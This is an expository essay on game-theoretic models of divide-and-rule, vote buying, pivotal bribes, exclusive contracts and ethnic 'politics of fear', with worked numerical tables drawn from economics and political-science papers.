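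Acemoglu and colleagues think that unequal treatment is easy where groups live in different regions, belong to different ethnic groups or grow different crops. They build on the political scientist Robert Bates, who described how Ghana's government taxed cocoa farmers heavily while subsidizing their seed and fertilizer. The government could choose which farmers received the subsidies, so it could withdraw them from anyone who caused trouble.

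The third assumption is that each group acts as one person. Acemoglu and colleagues justify it by noting that nobody loses anything by taking political action in their model, so nobody has a reason to free-ride. Where action is dangerous, as in Tullock's account of revolution, a group may never manage to make a proposal, so the ruler needs no counter-offer. A group that acts through leaders is also cheaper to bribe, since the ruler can pay the leaders and ignore everyone else. Both possibilities would help the ruler, so the model may underestimate how secure he is.

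### When division costs the ruler money

In the kleptocracy model, division costs the ruler nothing, because the groups never fight each other and he never pays the bribe. In *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* (2023), the political scientist Brenton Kenkel models divisions that lead to real conflict. Factions split their labour between producing, resisting the government and fighting one another over what is left after tax. With more factions, each expects a smaller share of what is left, so they resist less and produce less.

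The table shows a simple version, calculated with formulas from the online appendix to *Social Conflict and the Predatory State*. A united population would produce 100 if it spent all its time working. In the last column, the government lives off a mine worth 100 instead of taxing labour.

| Factions | Output | Tax rate | Revenue from taxing labour | Revenue from the mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 0 |
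| 2 | 50 | 67% | 33 | 50 |
| 3 | 33 | 75% | 25 | 67 |
| 4 | 25 | 80% | 20 | 75 |

A government that taxes labour can charge a divided population a higher rate, but people then produce so much less that its revenue falls. The mine is worth 100 however little anyone works, so a government that owns it gains from every additional faction. With one faction and nothing to produce, people spend all their time resisting, and the government gets nothing. Kenkel concludes that only governments that rely on income from natural resources or similar sources gain from divide-and-rule. For a government with both kinds of income, revenue first falls and then rises as the number of factions grows.

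Unequal taxes don't help the government that depends on labour. In the appendix, Kenkel shows that the faction paying the higher rate works less and fights more, and ends up with at least as large a share as the other. This doesn't contradict the kleptocracy model, where unequal taxes are essential, because the two rulers use them for different purposes. Acemoglu's ruler threatens to tax the groups unequally for one period to stay in power, while Kenkel's government taxes them unequally to try to raise more revenue. Nobody can overthrow Kenkel's government, so his result doesn't cover a ruler who would accept a smaller income in exchange for safety.

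A conqueror from outside is in a different position, because he wants to win before he collects anything. In another part of the appendix, the factions choose between fighting an invader and fighting one another to become the next government. The more factions there are, the smaller each one's chance of ruling afterwards, so each puts less effort into fighting the invader, who is then more likely to win.

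A post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva about an early version of Kenkel's paper calls divide-and-conquer a second-best strategy. It argues that a conqueror would rather rule a united population, but benefits from turning groups against each other once they are divided. A commenter who had written on the subject replied that uniting people makes sense only if the ruler can count on their loyalty, because otherwise unity also makes resistance more dangerous.

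A ruler may also let a conflict burn because stopping it would cost too much. In De Luca, Sekeris and Vargas (2018), *Beyond divide and rule*, each ethnic group owns part of the country's natural resources and can fight for the rest. The ruler divides a fixed budget between troops to guard the resources and officials to collect taxes.

Suppose a country has resources worth 100 and two groups, each with labour worth 100. If nobody guards the resources, each group puts labour worth 25 into fighting and has an even chance of winning everything, so it gains 25 on average after subtracting that labour. Any group that owns resources worth less than 25 therefore starts a war. The fighting cuts the country's total income from 300 to 250.

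Now suppose that if the ruler pays for enough troops to stop the fighting, he can collect only 20% of that income, but if he spends the whole budget on tax officials, he can collect 30%. He gets 60 with peace and 75 with war, so he lets the groups fight. In the full model he splits the budget, and the less effective his troops are, the less he spends on them and the worse the fighting gets.

This ruler doesn't want the war. If the resources were shared evenly enough that neither group wanted to fight, he could put everything into tax collection and take 30% of 300, which is 90. Inequality between groups costs him money here too, though for a different reason than in the kleptocracy model. He faces no threat of overthrow whether or not the groups fight, so the model shows why a greedy ruler might tolerate a civil war, but not whether the war also protects him.

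De Luca and colleagues compared their model with data on civil wars between 1988 and 1999. Ethnically divided autocracies were more likely to be at war when they had a weak ruler and oil or diamonds, and more likely still when those resources were spread unevenly across ethnic groups' territories. This pattern fits the model and held after controlling for the usual predictors of civil war. But it would also appear if weak rulers wanted to stop the fighting and couldn't, and country-level data can't easily distinguish that from a decision to let it continue.

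## Can a majority be bought for almost nothing?

The kleptocrat never has to pay his bribe, but patient groups can still force him to cut his taxes. Somebody trying to buy a committee's votes can sometimes do better. With the right offers, she can get every member to vote for a proposal they all oppose, and pay almost nothing.

### Three neighbours and a developer

In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses. The sale needs two of the three votes. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour 100, so all three oppose it.

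Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes. She also promises to add 100 if the sale would have failed without his vote. Dal Bó calls these offers pivotal bribes. One neighbour's payoffs then depend on the other two as follows:

| Yes votes from the other two | He votes no | He votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −100 | −99.99 |

In the middle row, his yes vote carries the sale and costs him 100, but the developer pays him back and adds the penny. In every row he is a penny better off voting yes. Voting yes is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for him whatever the others do, so all three neighbours vote yes. But the sale needed only two votes, so nobody's vote was pivotal and the developer owes nobody the 100. She gets the land for three pennies in bribes, and each neighbour loses 99.99.

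The offers turn the vote into a three-player prisoners' dilemma. Promising one another to vote no doesn't help the neighbours, because each would gain a penny by breaking the promise. Keeping their offers secret from one another doesn't help either, because voting yes is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each neighbour whatever the others do. The developer could even avoid paying the pennies. In Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2000), a longer version of the paper, she promises each neighbour slightly more than 100 for a pivotal yes vote and nothing otherwise. Voting yes is then better than voting no if the vote is pivotal, but a neighbour who is sure that his won't be has no reason to prefer either.

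The same trick works on a committee of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. If 51 votes out of 101 are enough, the developer needs to make pivotal offers to only 52 members, because with one spare vote nobody is pivotal. She could also make them to 70 members or to all 101, so this kind of bribery can produce a narrow win, a large majority or a unanimous vote. It fails under a unanimity rule because every yes vote is then pivotal, and the developer in the example would owe all three neighbours their 100.

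The developer will go ahead however little she gains. If the houses would earn her only 10, she would still spend her three pennies, and the neighbours would lose 300 between them. A single owner who stood to lose 300 would turn down any price she was willing to pay.

### What the developer needs

The developer has to see how each neighbour voted to know whose vote was pivotal. Dal Bó calculates that if the developer can pay only for a yes vote, or only for a successful sale, she must compensate two neighbours in full, which costs 200. With 101 members and a simple majority, the cost would be 5,100.

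The offer also works only if the neighbours believe that she could and would pay. If exactly two of them voted yes, both would be pivotal and she would owe them 200.02, though she never expects to pay this. Dal Bó notes that a briber may save money if the committee overestimates her wealth or how much she stands to gain.

The developer can buy the majority for almost nothing only if the neighbours care about whether the sale goes through and not about how they themselves vote. Suppose that voting yes also gives each of them a personal loss of 10, from guilt or from trouble with people who hold him to account. The developer then has to pay each neighbour that 10 whether or not his vote is pivotal, so her bill rises to about 30. If the personal loss were above 200, it would be cheaper for her to buy two votes outright.

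Finally, the neighbours must be unable to make binding contracts with one another. If they had agreed in advance that anyone who voted yes would pay the others a large fine, voting yes would no longer be a dominant strategy. Political parties may protect legislators similarly, by making their promises to one another enforceable.

### Deals that harm those who refuse

Vote buying is a special case of a more general problem. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, models one "principal" who offers contracts to many "agents", each of whose payoffs depends on what all of them sign. An agent accepts if he does at least as well as he would by refusing. When the principal makes her offers publicly and commits to them, her profit is therefore

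everyone's total gain − the sum of what each agent would get by refusing alone

Suppose the houses would earn the developer 10. The total gain to her and the three neighbours is then 10 − 300 = −290. A neighbour who refuses alone still loses 100, because the other two votes carry the sale, so the neighbours' payoffs from refusing add up to −300. The developer's profit is −290 − (−300) = 10. She gains from a deal that makes the group much worse off, because the deal also lowers what each neighbour would get by refusing.

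Segal finds that there will be too many deals when each one harms the people who refuse, and too few when each one helps them. Corporate takeovers can produce either result. If a buyer would run a company better, shareholders who keep their shares benefit, so each prefers to let the others sell. If the buyer would loot the company, shareholders who keep their shares lose, so each has a reason to sell quickly, even at a poor price. A ruler is like the looter when a deal with one target weakens the remaining targets.

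The developer could do even better if she could charge the neighbours as well as pay them, and if their contracts were binding. Segal shows that a principal who can make each contract depend on everybody's answers will choose the outcome with the largest total gain and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. Here, the developer would leave the green space alone and charge each neighbour almost 100 for doing so, collecting nearly 300 in total. If one neighbour refused to pay, the other two would be bound by contract to vote for the sale.

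This scheme makes everyone's answer matter, which is hard to arrange in a large group. Segal considers a small chance that any one answer is lost, for example in the post. If the group is large enough that some answers are almost always lost, each agent's own answer makes hardly any difference, and inefficient deals return.

### Signing up buyers one at a time

A seller can exploit its customers in the same way without a vote. Suppose a rival could sell the same product at a lower price but needs enough customers to cover its fixed costs. The existing seller, or incumbent, asks buyers to sign contracts that forbid them to buy from anyone else. Economists call this *naked exclusion*, after the title of a 1991 article by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, which Segal and Michael Whinston reworked in 2000.

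Suppose there are three buyers, and the rival stays out if two of them sign. Each buyer loses 9 if the rival stays out, and a buyer who signs loses 9 even if the rival comes in, because he must still pay the incumbent's higher price.

If the incumbent approaches all three at once, they face something like a stag hunt. Each may as well sign for nothing if he expects the others to sign, because his refusal wouldn't bring the rival in, but he will hold out for 9 if he expects them to refuse. The incumbent can avoid depending on their expectations by paying two of them 9 each, after which the third has no reason to refuse. That costs 18, or 27 if the incumbent must offer everyone the same terms.

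*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal 2003) studies what happens when the principal can't steer agents to the equilibrium she prefers, or can't offer them different contracts. The effects of these restrictions depend on whether agents become more or less eager to deal with the principal as others do so. These buyers become more eager to sign as others sign, so both restrictions cost the incumbent money.

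Now suppose that the incumbent approaches Ann, Ben and Carl in that order, and that each publicly signs or refuses for good. If keeping the rival out is worth 20 to the incumbent, it doesn't have to pay anyone. The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

1. If Ann has signed and Ben has refused, the incumbent needs Carl. Carl can let the rival in by refusing, so he asks for 9, and the incumbent pays.
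2. If Ann has signed, Ben therefore knows that the rival will stay out even if he refuses. He signs for nothing.
3. If Ann has refused, the incumbent needs both Ben and Carl. Each of them can let the rival in, so each asks for 9. The total is 18, and the incumbent pays because it stands to make 20.
4. Ann therefore knows that the rival will stay out whatever she does. She signs for nothing, and so does Ben.

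The incumbent makes 20 and the three buyers lose 27. As in the kleptocracy model, the incumbent's willingness to spend money is enough, so it doesn't have to spend any.

If the rival's absence is worth only 12 to the incumbent, the third step changes. Buying both Ben and Carl would cost more than 12, so if Ann refuses, the incumbent gives up and the rival comes in. Refusing now saves Ann 9, so she won't sign for less. Once she has signed, the incumbent needs only one more buyer. Ben signs for nothing because he knows the incumbent would pay Carl 9 if necessary, and the incumbent has spent 9 to make 12. If the rival's absence were worth less than 9, the incumbent couldn't afford even one decisive signature.

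Adding a fourth buyer while still requiring two signatures makes the buyers easier to exploit, because Ann no longer gets even her 9. If she refuses, three buyers are left and the incumbent needs two of them, which is the case just described. It can buy those two signatures for 9, which is less than 12, so Ann can't let the rival in by refusing. She signs for nothing and the next buyer does the same. The buyers now lose 36 between them.

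### Why bribing more people can cost less

The developer's trick depends on paying people according to how others voted. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, rule that out by letting the vote buyer pay a member only for his own yes vote. They also assume that if there is more than one equilibrium, the committee plays the one in which the proposal is most likely to fail. They look for the cheapest public offers that leave no equilibrium in which it can fail.

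In the main example, a committee of three decides by majority, and each member privately knows how much he would lose if the proposal passed. The others consider any loss between 0 and 100 equally likely. If the buyer bribes only two members, the third votes no. If one bribed member accepts, the other's vote decides the outcome, so the buyer must pay each of them 100, or 200 in total, to be certain of their votes.

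Suppose instead that she offers 30 to each of the three members. They can't settle on a cut-off of 66.7, voting yes only when their losses are below it. If they did, each would vote yes with probability 2/3. A member is pivotal when exactly one of the other two votes yes, which would have a probability of 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. A member whose loss is exactly 66.7 would therefore expect to lose 66.7 × 4/9, or 29.6, by voting yes. Since the bribe is 30, he would rather accept, and so would a member who stands to lose slightly more.

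The cut-off can't stay anywhere else either. With a cut-off of 100*v*, the expected cost to the member at the cut-off is 100 × 2*v*²(1 − *v*), which peaks at about 29.6 when *v* is 2/3. With any larger bribe, the only equilibrium is for everybody to vote yes. The buyer pays about 89 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two members.

Each extra bribe costs money, but it also lowers the chance that any one member is pivotal, so each member will accept a smaller bribe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the buyer should bribe at least about one and a half times as many members as she needs, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. When losses vary as widely as in the example, she should bribe everybody. This may help explain why legislatures often pass bills with far more votes than necessary.

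The table gives the cost of certain passage for other committees, calculated from their formulas. Losses again lie anywhere between 0 and 100.

| Members | Votes needed | Private offers | Public offers, members vote at once | Public offers, members vote in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 200 | 89 | 150 |
| 9 | 5 | 500 | 130 | 180 |
| 9 | 7 | 700 | 214 | 300 |
| 9 | 9 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 101 | 51 | 5,100 | 404 | 198 |
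| 101 | 67 | 6,700 | 561 | 289 |
| 101 | 101 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |

Large committees are cheap to bribe for their size. A committee of 101 needs about 25 times as many votes to pass a proposal as a committee of 3, but bribing it costs only 4.5 times as much when everyone votes at once. When members vote in turn, the early voters take their bribes and rely on later ones to stop the proposal. In the committee of 101, the bribes offered to the last 51 voters must add up to 100, so about 2 each is enough.

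A committee is more expensive to buy when the voting rule is more demanding, and most expensive under unanimity. With nine members voting at once, the buyer pays 312 if she needs eight votes and 900 if she needs nine. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier working paper, finds that diversity among the members also raises the cost under a demanding rule, but can raise or lower it under other rules.

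The buyer also gains from making her bribes public. If she makes them privately, a member can't check how many others she has bribed, and he suspects that she has bribed only as many as she needs. His vote would then be pivotal, so he asks for 100. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, similarly find for a wider class of deals that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if each agent sees only his own offer and, if it surprises him, assumes that the others' offers haven't changed. Dal Bó's pivotal bribes are an exception, because a yes vote is best for each neighbour whatever the others have been offered.

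The savings in the table also depend on the members' uncertainty about one another. Suppose they all know that each of them would lose exactly 100, and the buyer offers each of the three 50. One might accept while the other two refuse. Neither refuser would gain by switching, because the 50 is less than the 100 they would lose. To rule out this outcome, the buyer again has to pay two members 100 each.

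Equal bribes aren't always the cheapest. Suppose each of three members is equally likely to lose nothing or to lose 100. Members who lose nothing take any bribe, so nobody's chance of being pivotal can exceed 50%, and a member who would lose 100 expects to lose at most 50 by voting yes. The buyer can offer two members 51 each, which they will certainly accept. The third then can't be pivotal, so she needs to offer him only 1. She pays 103 in total, compared with about 150 if she had to offer all three the same bribe.

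The logic resembles Winter's scheme for employers. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, characterizes the best scheme of this kind for a large class of contracts. The principal ranks the agents, offers the first a contract that is best for them to accept, and relies on each acceptance to persuade the next agent.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff think the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa may have understood some of this. During a trial in 1962, Hoffa used several middlemen to approach as many jurors as he could. His offers were small for what was at stake (one juror seemed content with help getting a promotion), and he kept making them after another juror reported him. A former associate who testified against him said Hoffa was trying to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest.

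A federal jury must be unanimous to convict, so Hoffa needed only one juror to hold out. In the model, though, bribing all twelve jurors, for about 38 in total, would be cheaper than paying one of them 100. But the model leaves out the risk of getting caught, which rises with every juror approached, and Hoffa eventually went to prison for jury tampering.

### Why politicians seem to sell so cheaply

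Tullock, whose citizen had so little reason to join a revolution, also noticed that political favours seem to cost far less than they are worth. Other economists call this the Tullock paradox. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, collect examples:

- The New York congressman Mario Biaggi used his influence to save a huge Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy, and received three Florida vacations worth $3,000.
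- In the 1790s, Georgia legislators sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, or about 1.4 cents an acre, in return for bribes of about $1,000 each. All but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election.
- The 56 members of the two congressional committees that write tax law had power over $400 billion of revenue, and raised $20 million for their re-election campaigns in a recent year. That is one dollar for every $20,000.

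More systematic figures also suggest that influence can be cheap. Dal Bó cites data on American interest groups, published by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder in 2003, in which the benefits averaged about 10,000 times what the groups spent. But a group that spent money and then got what it wanted might have got it anyway, and some donors aren't trying to buy anything.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that prices are low because voters often punish a whole legislature or party for a bad law, including the members who opposed it. After the Watergate scandal, for example, the Republicans lost 48 seats in the House in 1974. A legislator who expects a bad bill to pass will therefore suffer for it however he votes, so he might as well take the money. Scruples don't explain the low prices, because the remaining votes should become more expensive if some legislators refuse to sell.

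One example compares an autocrat with a legislature of five members. A bill is worth 14 to a lobbyist, but the autocrat would lose 50 by passing it because it makes a revolution more likely, so he refuses. In the legislature, each member loses 10 if the bill passes, however he voted, and 5 if he votes for it and it fails. Whether the lobbyist succeeds depends on what the members expect. If they expect the bill to fail, each wants 5 for his vote, and the lobbyist gives up because three votes would cost 15. If they expect it to pass, each will vote for it in return for almost nothing, although together they lose 50.

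Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that if a bill is worth 80 to the lobbyist, the legislature will certainly sell it for almost nothing, because the lobbyist could afford the 15. But they don't allow for a legislator whose own vote is decisive. If the lobbyist offers three members slightly more than 5 and two of them accept, the third would gain just over 5 and lose 10 by accepting too, so he refuses and the bill fails. To be sure of three votes, the lobbyist must offer each of them 10. The total of 30 is still a bargain, but legislators who trusted one another to hold out might get it.

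Their explanation also covers dictators who have no legislature. If an unpopular dictator's generals can't easily communicate and all expect him to survive, he can keep their support for very little, because a general who deserts alone loses his privileges, and perhaps his life, without bringing the dictator down.

Legislators who understand how cheaply they would sell their votes have a reason to ban bribery, which would otherwise be strange. Rasmusen and Ramseyer also expect legislators to charge more when they can coordinate. One observer estimated that members of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which had disciplined factions, received $2.5 billion in payments between 1966 and 1975.

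Other explanations fit the anecdotes. Lobbyists may pay less because a later legislature can repeal the law, because they aren't sure of winning, or because they approach politicians who already partly agree with them. None of these requires a legislator to think about whether his vote is pivotal, and the ratio of benefits to spending isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

If favours are this cheap, we would expect rival groups to bid for them too. Dal Bó accepts that buying a committee for nothing becomes impossible once a second briber is present, but argues that it can still happen if entering the contest costs even a little.

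## Do rival buyers make targets harder to buy?

Dal Bó's developer got the green space for three pennies because nobody was bidding against her. Suppose a ruler wants a five-member legislature to pass a bill, and the legislators care only about money. If he is the only buyer, he can pay any three of them a penny each and doesn't need pivotal bribes. Now suppose a rival would pay to block the bill.

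### Why a larger majority can be cheaper

In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) give each buyer one turn. The ruler makes his offers first, and the rival sees them before she makes hers. Each legislator then votes for whoever offered more, or for the rival if the offers are equal. Each buyer knows how much the other is willing to spend.

Suppose blocking the bill is worth 12 to the rival, so she'll do it only if it costs her less than 12. She needs three votes. If the ruler bribes three legislators, the other two vote with her anyway, and she has to win back only one. She'll choose whichever of the three is cheapest, so he must pay each of them 12. If he bribes a fourth legislator, she has to win back two, and paying each of the four 6 is enough to stop her.

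| Legislators the ruler bribes | Votes the rival must win back | Bribe for each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

The ruler needs only three votes, but he buys the fourth and fifth because they let him pay the other three less. The saving grows with the size of the legislature. If he needs *m* votes out of 2*m* − 1 and buys *k* spare ones, he pays 12 × (*m* + *k*)/(*k* + 1) in total. In a legislature of 101, a bare majority would cost him 612, and bribing everybody would cost him about 24.

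The rival spends nothing in equilibrium. Her money is an off-path threat, like the kleptocrat's bribe, but it works against the ruler. An observer would see a buyer paying many legislators and no sign of an opponent.

Moving last is also a large advantage. If the bill is worth 15 to the ruler, he won't spend the 20 and gives up, even though he wants it passed more than his rival wants it blocked. The legislators then get next to nothing.

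Most earlier models of vote buying predicted or assumed a bare majority. A bare majority can still be cheapest if some legislators dislike voting for the bill. In the example, buying a fourth vote saves the ruler 12, so he buys it unless that legislator wants more than 12 on top of the ordinary bribe. Buying a fifth saves him only another 4.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out when a bare majority or a unanimous one is cheapest to buy, and showed that Groseclose and Snyder's condition for bare majorities was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, admitted the error and corrected the condition by assuming that the winner leaves at least one coalition member unbribed. They still expect bare majorities to be rare.

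### What happens when the bidding stays open

The ruler's trouble comes from having only one turn. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, let the buyers keep answering each other until neither changes who would win. Nobody can lower an offer once it is made. The buyers can compete in either of two ways:

- With an *up-front payment*, the buyer pays for the vote and controls it, and the money is gone even if the buyer's side loses.
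- With a *campaign promise*, the buyer pays only after winning, and pays the voter however he or she voted.

The first case is up-front payments, with the same five legislators. If the bill is worth 15 to the ruler and blocking it is worth 12 to the rival, the ruler can pay up to 5 for each of three votes and the rival up to 4. She doesn't bid, because she knows she would lose and still have to pay for the votes she had bought. The ruler then gets his bill for three pennies. In Groseclose and Snyder's version, 15 wasn't enough to win.

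Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky explain the difference in *Vote Buying* (2004), an earlier version of the paper. In open bidding, a buyer that has been outbid can spend the money on someone else, which it can't do if it has only one turn.

With campaign promises, by contrast, a buyer who loses pays nothing and so has no reason to stop bidding early. The 2008 paper illustrates the difference with an example in which Dora, Emil and Fay decide by majority and offers must be in whole numbers. If the ruler wins, Dora loses 3.1, Emil loses 2.1 and Fay gains 5.1. Winning is worth 4.2 to the ruler and 2.2 to the rival.

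1. The ruler already has Fay and needs one more vote. Emil is cheaper than Dora, so the ruler promises him 3.
2. The rival promises Emil 1. With the 2.1 he saves if she wins, that comes to 3.1, and he goes back to her.
3. The ruler raises his promise to 4, and the rival raises hers to 2.
4. The ruler would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to him. The rival wins and pays Emil 2.

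If the buyers pay up front instead, the ruler wins. He offers 1 a vote, everyone tries to sell to him, and he pays 2 in all. The rival could match his offer of 1, but he would then raise it to 2 a vote, which she couldn't match.

With promises, then, the ruler has to overcome both the rival's money and the voters' dislike of him. He wins only if his valuation is at least as large as the rival's plus the cheapest sum that would win over a bare majority, which is 3 here. With up-front payments, the voters' opinions drop out and the buyer with more at stake wins. (If the buyers have fixed budgets that they can't exceed, the larger budget wins.)

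In this example the ruler's victory is worth 4.1 to the five people together, including the buyers, and the rival's is worth 2.2, so vote buying gives a higher total than promises. Neither system counts everybody's preferences, though, and Dekel and colleagues point out that examples in which vote buying lowers the total are just as easy to construct.

The 2004 version also covers legislators who care about how they vote as well as about who wins. Suppose the ruler has 100 to spend and the rival has 80. Two of the three legislators lean slightly towards the ruler, and the third would need 30.5 to vote with him. The rival offers 55 to one of the ruler's supporters and 25 to the third legislator, so the ruler needs one more vote. He should pay the third legislator 56. The rival's 55 then stays tied up, and she has only 25 left to spend, which he can match with his remaining 44. If he instead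 won back his supporter for 55, the rival could spend her freed 55 on his other supporter, and he would have only 45 left.

So the true price of a vote is what the buyer pays for it plus any money this frees up for the other side. For this reason, when budgets are large, raising a legislator's preference for the ruler's side by 1 helps the ruler about as much as adding 0.5 to his budget.

### Who ends up with the money

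Suppose the bill is now worth 25 to the ruler, so he wins every version of the contest. Blocking it is still worth 12 to the rival, and the five legislators again care only about money.

| Contest | What the ruler pays | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | a few pennies | any three legislators |
| One turn each, rival last | 20 | all five, 4 each |
| Open bidding, up-front payments | a few pennies | any three legislators |
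| Open bidding, promises | about 12 | anything from one legislator to all five |

A rival therefore makes the legislators more expensive only under some rules. When the legislators also differ in what they want, the promises go to the few near the middle because they are the cheapest to win over. Emil got 2 because he didn't care much either way, while Dora and Fay cared more and got nothing.

A rival with no chance of winning can still raise the price. In another example from the 2004 paper, the ruler has 90, the rival has 30, and the buyers can use both kinds of offer. The rival promises each of three voters 10 if she wins, so the ruler has to pay two of them 10 each up front. Because the rival loses, her promises cost her nothing, but she also gains nothing by making them, so the voters can't count on her to do it.

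The result for up-front payments also assumes that each voter sells to the highest bidder without considering whether the vote is pivotal. Dekel and colleagues defend this assumption for large elections, where a few unpredictable voters make any one vote very unlikely to decide the outcome. The assumption is much less plausible in a committee of three. Emil might notice that the ruler can't win without his vote, and refuse to sell it for 1 when he would lose 2.1 by doing so.

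The buyers also have to know roughly what winning is worth to their rivals. The price can stay low even if they are slightly uncertain about this. But Dekel and colleagues found an equilibrium in which the sellers receive substantial sums in a related auction with private valuations. The researchers think it very likely that a similar equilibrium exists here.

### Rivals who stay away

All this assumes that the rival enters the bidding. Dal Bó argues that even a small entry cost could leave capture free, and open bidding with up-front payments shows how. The rival would lose to a ruler who has 25 at stake, so she gains nothing by entering. If she has to spend even a penny to find out which legislators are for sale, she stays out. This depends on the ruler being able to respond to her bids. If she could bid last, she could wait for the ruler to pay his three pennies, buy one of the three legislators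 back for a penny or two, and come out nearly 12 ahead. Only an entry cost of almost 12 would then keep her out.

Sometimes the natural rival buyer can't organize. Dal Bó mentions that a regulated firm is better placed to lobby its regulator than its customers are. The customers face Olson's free-rider problem.

Dekel and colleagues describe one way around this problem. Before the bidding, each side's supporters donate in turn, and the rounds continue as long as somebody adds money. If a side is slightly short and only one supporter hasn't given yet, she knows that her side will lose unless she gives. The side whose supporters care more in total wins, except in near-ties. This requires everyone to see the running total and know how much the others care, conditions that a company's customers are unlikely to meet.

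The ruler can also buy off the rival. When the rival has the last turn, he pays the five legislators a total of 20. He could instead promise the rival slightly more than 12, due after the vote, if she stays out. She can't do better by blocking the bill, so she accepts. He then pays the legislators almost nothing and saves nearly 8, while they lose almost all of the 20. The rival has to trust him to pay after the bill passes, so this kind of collusion is easier between buyers who expect to deal with each other again.

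A second buyer does not make targets harder to buy if both buyers want the same outcome. For example, two developers who would both profit from a sale, whichever of them buys, have no reason to outbid each other, and each may prefer to let the other pay.

### Evidence from real votes and prices

Legislatures often pass bills with more votes than they need, as Groseclose and Snyder's model predicts. That isn't good evidence of a rival buyer, though, because Louis-Sidois and Musolff showed that a lone buyer may also bribe more members than necessary. Groseclose and Snyder's model differs in that the bribes depend on how much the losing side would have spent, which roll-call votes don't show. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting what winning is worth to each buyer. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019) tests the model in the laboratory.

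Dekel and colleagues rely on evidence about prices instead. They cite Anderson and Tollison (1990), who claim that vote buying was widespread in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot, that the payments were small, and that the end of vote buying contributed to the growth of social spending. This is what we would expect if parties had to switch from up-front payments to promises, although much else about government changed in the same period.

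They also cite the stock market, where some companies issue one class of share with votes and another without. An investor can in effect buy only the vote by buying a voting share and betting against a non-voting one. The two usually trade at similar prices, so votes are cheap, especially since the small difference covers every future vote at the company. But votes would also be cheap at a company that nobody is trying to take over.

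Campaign money has the same problem. The small sums in American politics fit a model in which the stronger buyer deters the weaker one and then pays almost nothing. But Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that campaign contributions are mostly a form of political participation and consumption, in which people give because they enjoy taking part, rather than an attempt to buy policy. If they are right, we can learn little from the size of contributions about what a legislator's vote would cost, with or without a rival buyer.

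## Why would a group support a ruler who robs it?

A ruler who cannot buy support may still keep his followers if they fear his rivals more than they resent him. Many autocrats have taken fortunes from their countries while much of the population supported them. Padró i Miquel (2007), in *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies*, explains this with a model of what he calls the politics of fear. The supporters know that their ruler robs them, but they tolerate it because removing him could bring to power a ruler from another ethnic group, who would rob them more.

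### The farmers' ruler and the miners' ruler

Suppose the farmers and the miners now belong to two ethnic groups of equal size. Everyone earns 10 a year, and the ruler comes from the farmers' group. He can set a different tax on each trade. In the version of the model that Acemoglu (2022), in *Political Agency Gone Wrong*, presents to his students, each year runs as follows:

1. The ruler announces a tax on farming and a tax on mining.
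2. The farmers decide whether to keep him. If they do, he collects the taxes and stays in power.
3. If they turn against him, he falls at once, and nobody pays tax that year because the state stops working. But the miners may seize power in the confusion. Let the chance of that be 50%.

The miners can't remove the ruler while the farmers support him. Their only defence is to take up farming. If a miner loses 1 a year by switching to farming, the ruler can tax mining at most 1 more than farming.

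Let *t* be what the ruler takes from each farmer, and *s* what a miners' ruler would take from each farmer. By removing their ruler, the farmers save *t* this year but risk paying *s* instead of *t* in every later year. If δ is the discount factor and γ is the chance that their group keeps power after a revolt, they keep him as long as

*t* ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − γ) × (*s* − *t*)

With δ at 0.8 and γ at 0.5, the right side is 2 × (*s* − *t*). A miners' ruler would be in the same position with the groups reversed, so he would tax farmers 1 more than miners, and *s* is 1 higher than *t*. The right side is therefore 2, and the farmers' ruler can take 2 from each farmer and 3 from each miner.

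At these taxes, the farmers gain nothing by removing the ruler. If they keep him, they have 8 a year, which is worth 40 today. If they remove him, they have 10 this year, followed by an even chance of 8 a year under another farmer or 7 a year under a miner. Those later years are worth 30 today, so the total is also 40. The farmers would remove him if he took any more, so he takes exactly 2 a year, and no ruler is ever removed.

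Replacing the ruler with another farmer wouldn't help for long, because the new ruler would set the same taxes. The farmers could do better if they agreed to throw out any ruler who took more than 1, and that a single lapse would end the agreement. The model excludes such agreements by assuming that people respond only to who holds power now and what he proposes.

### Why robbing the miners makes it easier to rob the farmers

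Now suppose that mining skills become more specialized, so that a miner loses 2 by changing trade instead of 1. Nothing has changed for the farmers, who still lose 1 by taking up mining. But their tax rises too:

| | Farmers' ruler takes from each farmer | Farmers' ruler takes from each miner | Miners' ruler would take from each miner | Miners' ruler would take from each farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
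| Miners lose 1 by changing trade | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Miners lose 2 by changing trade | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

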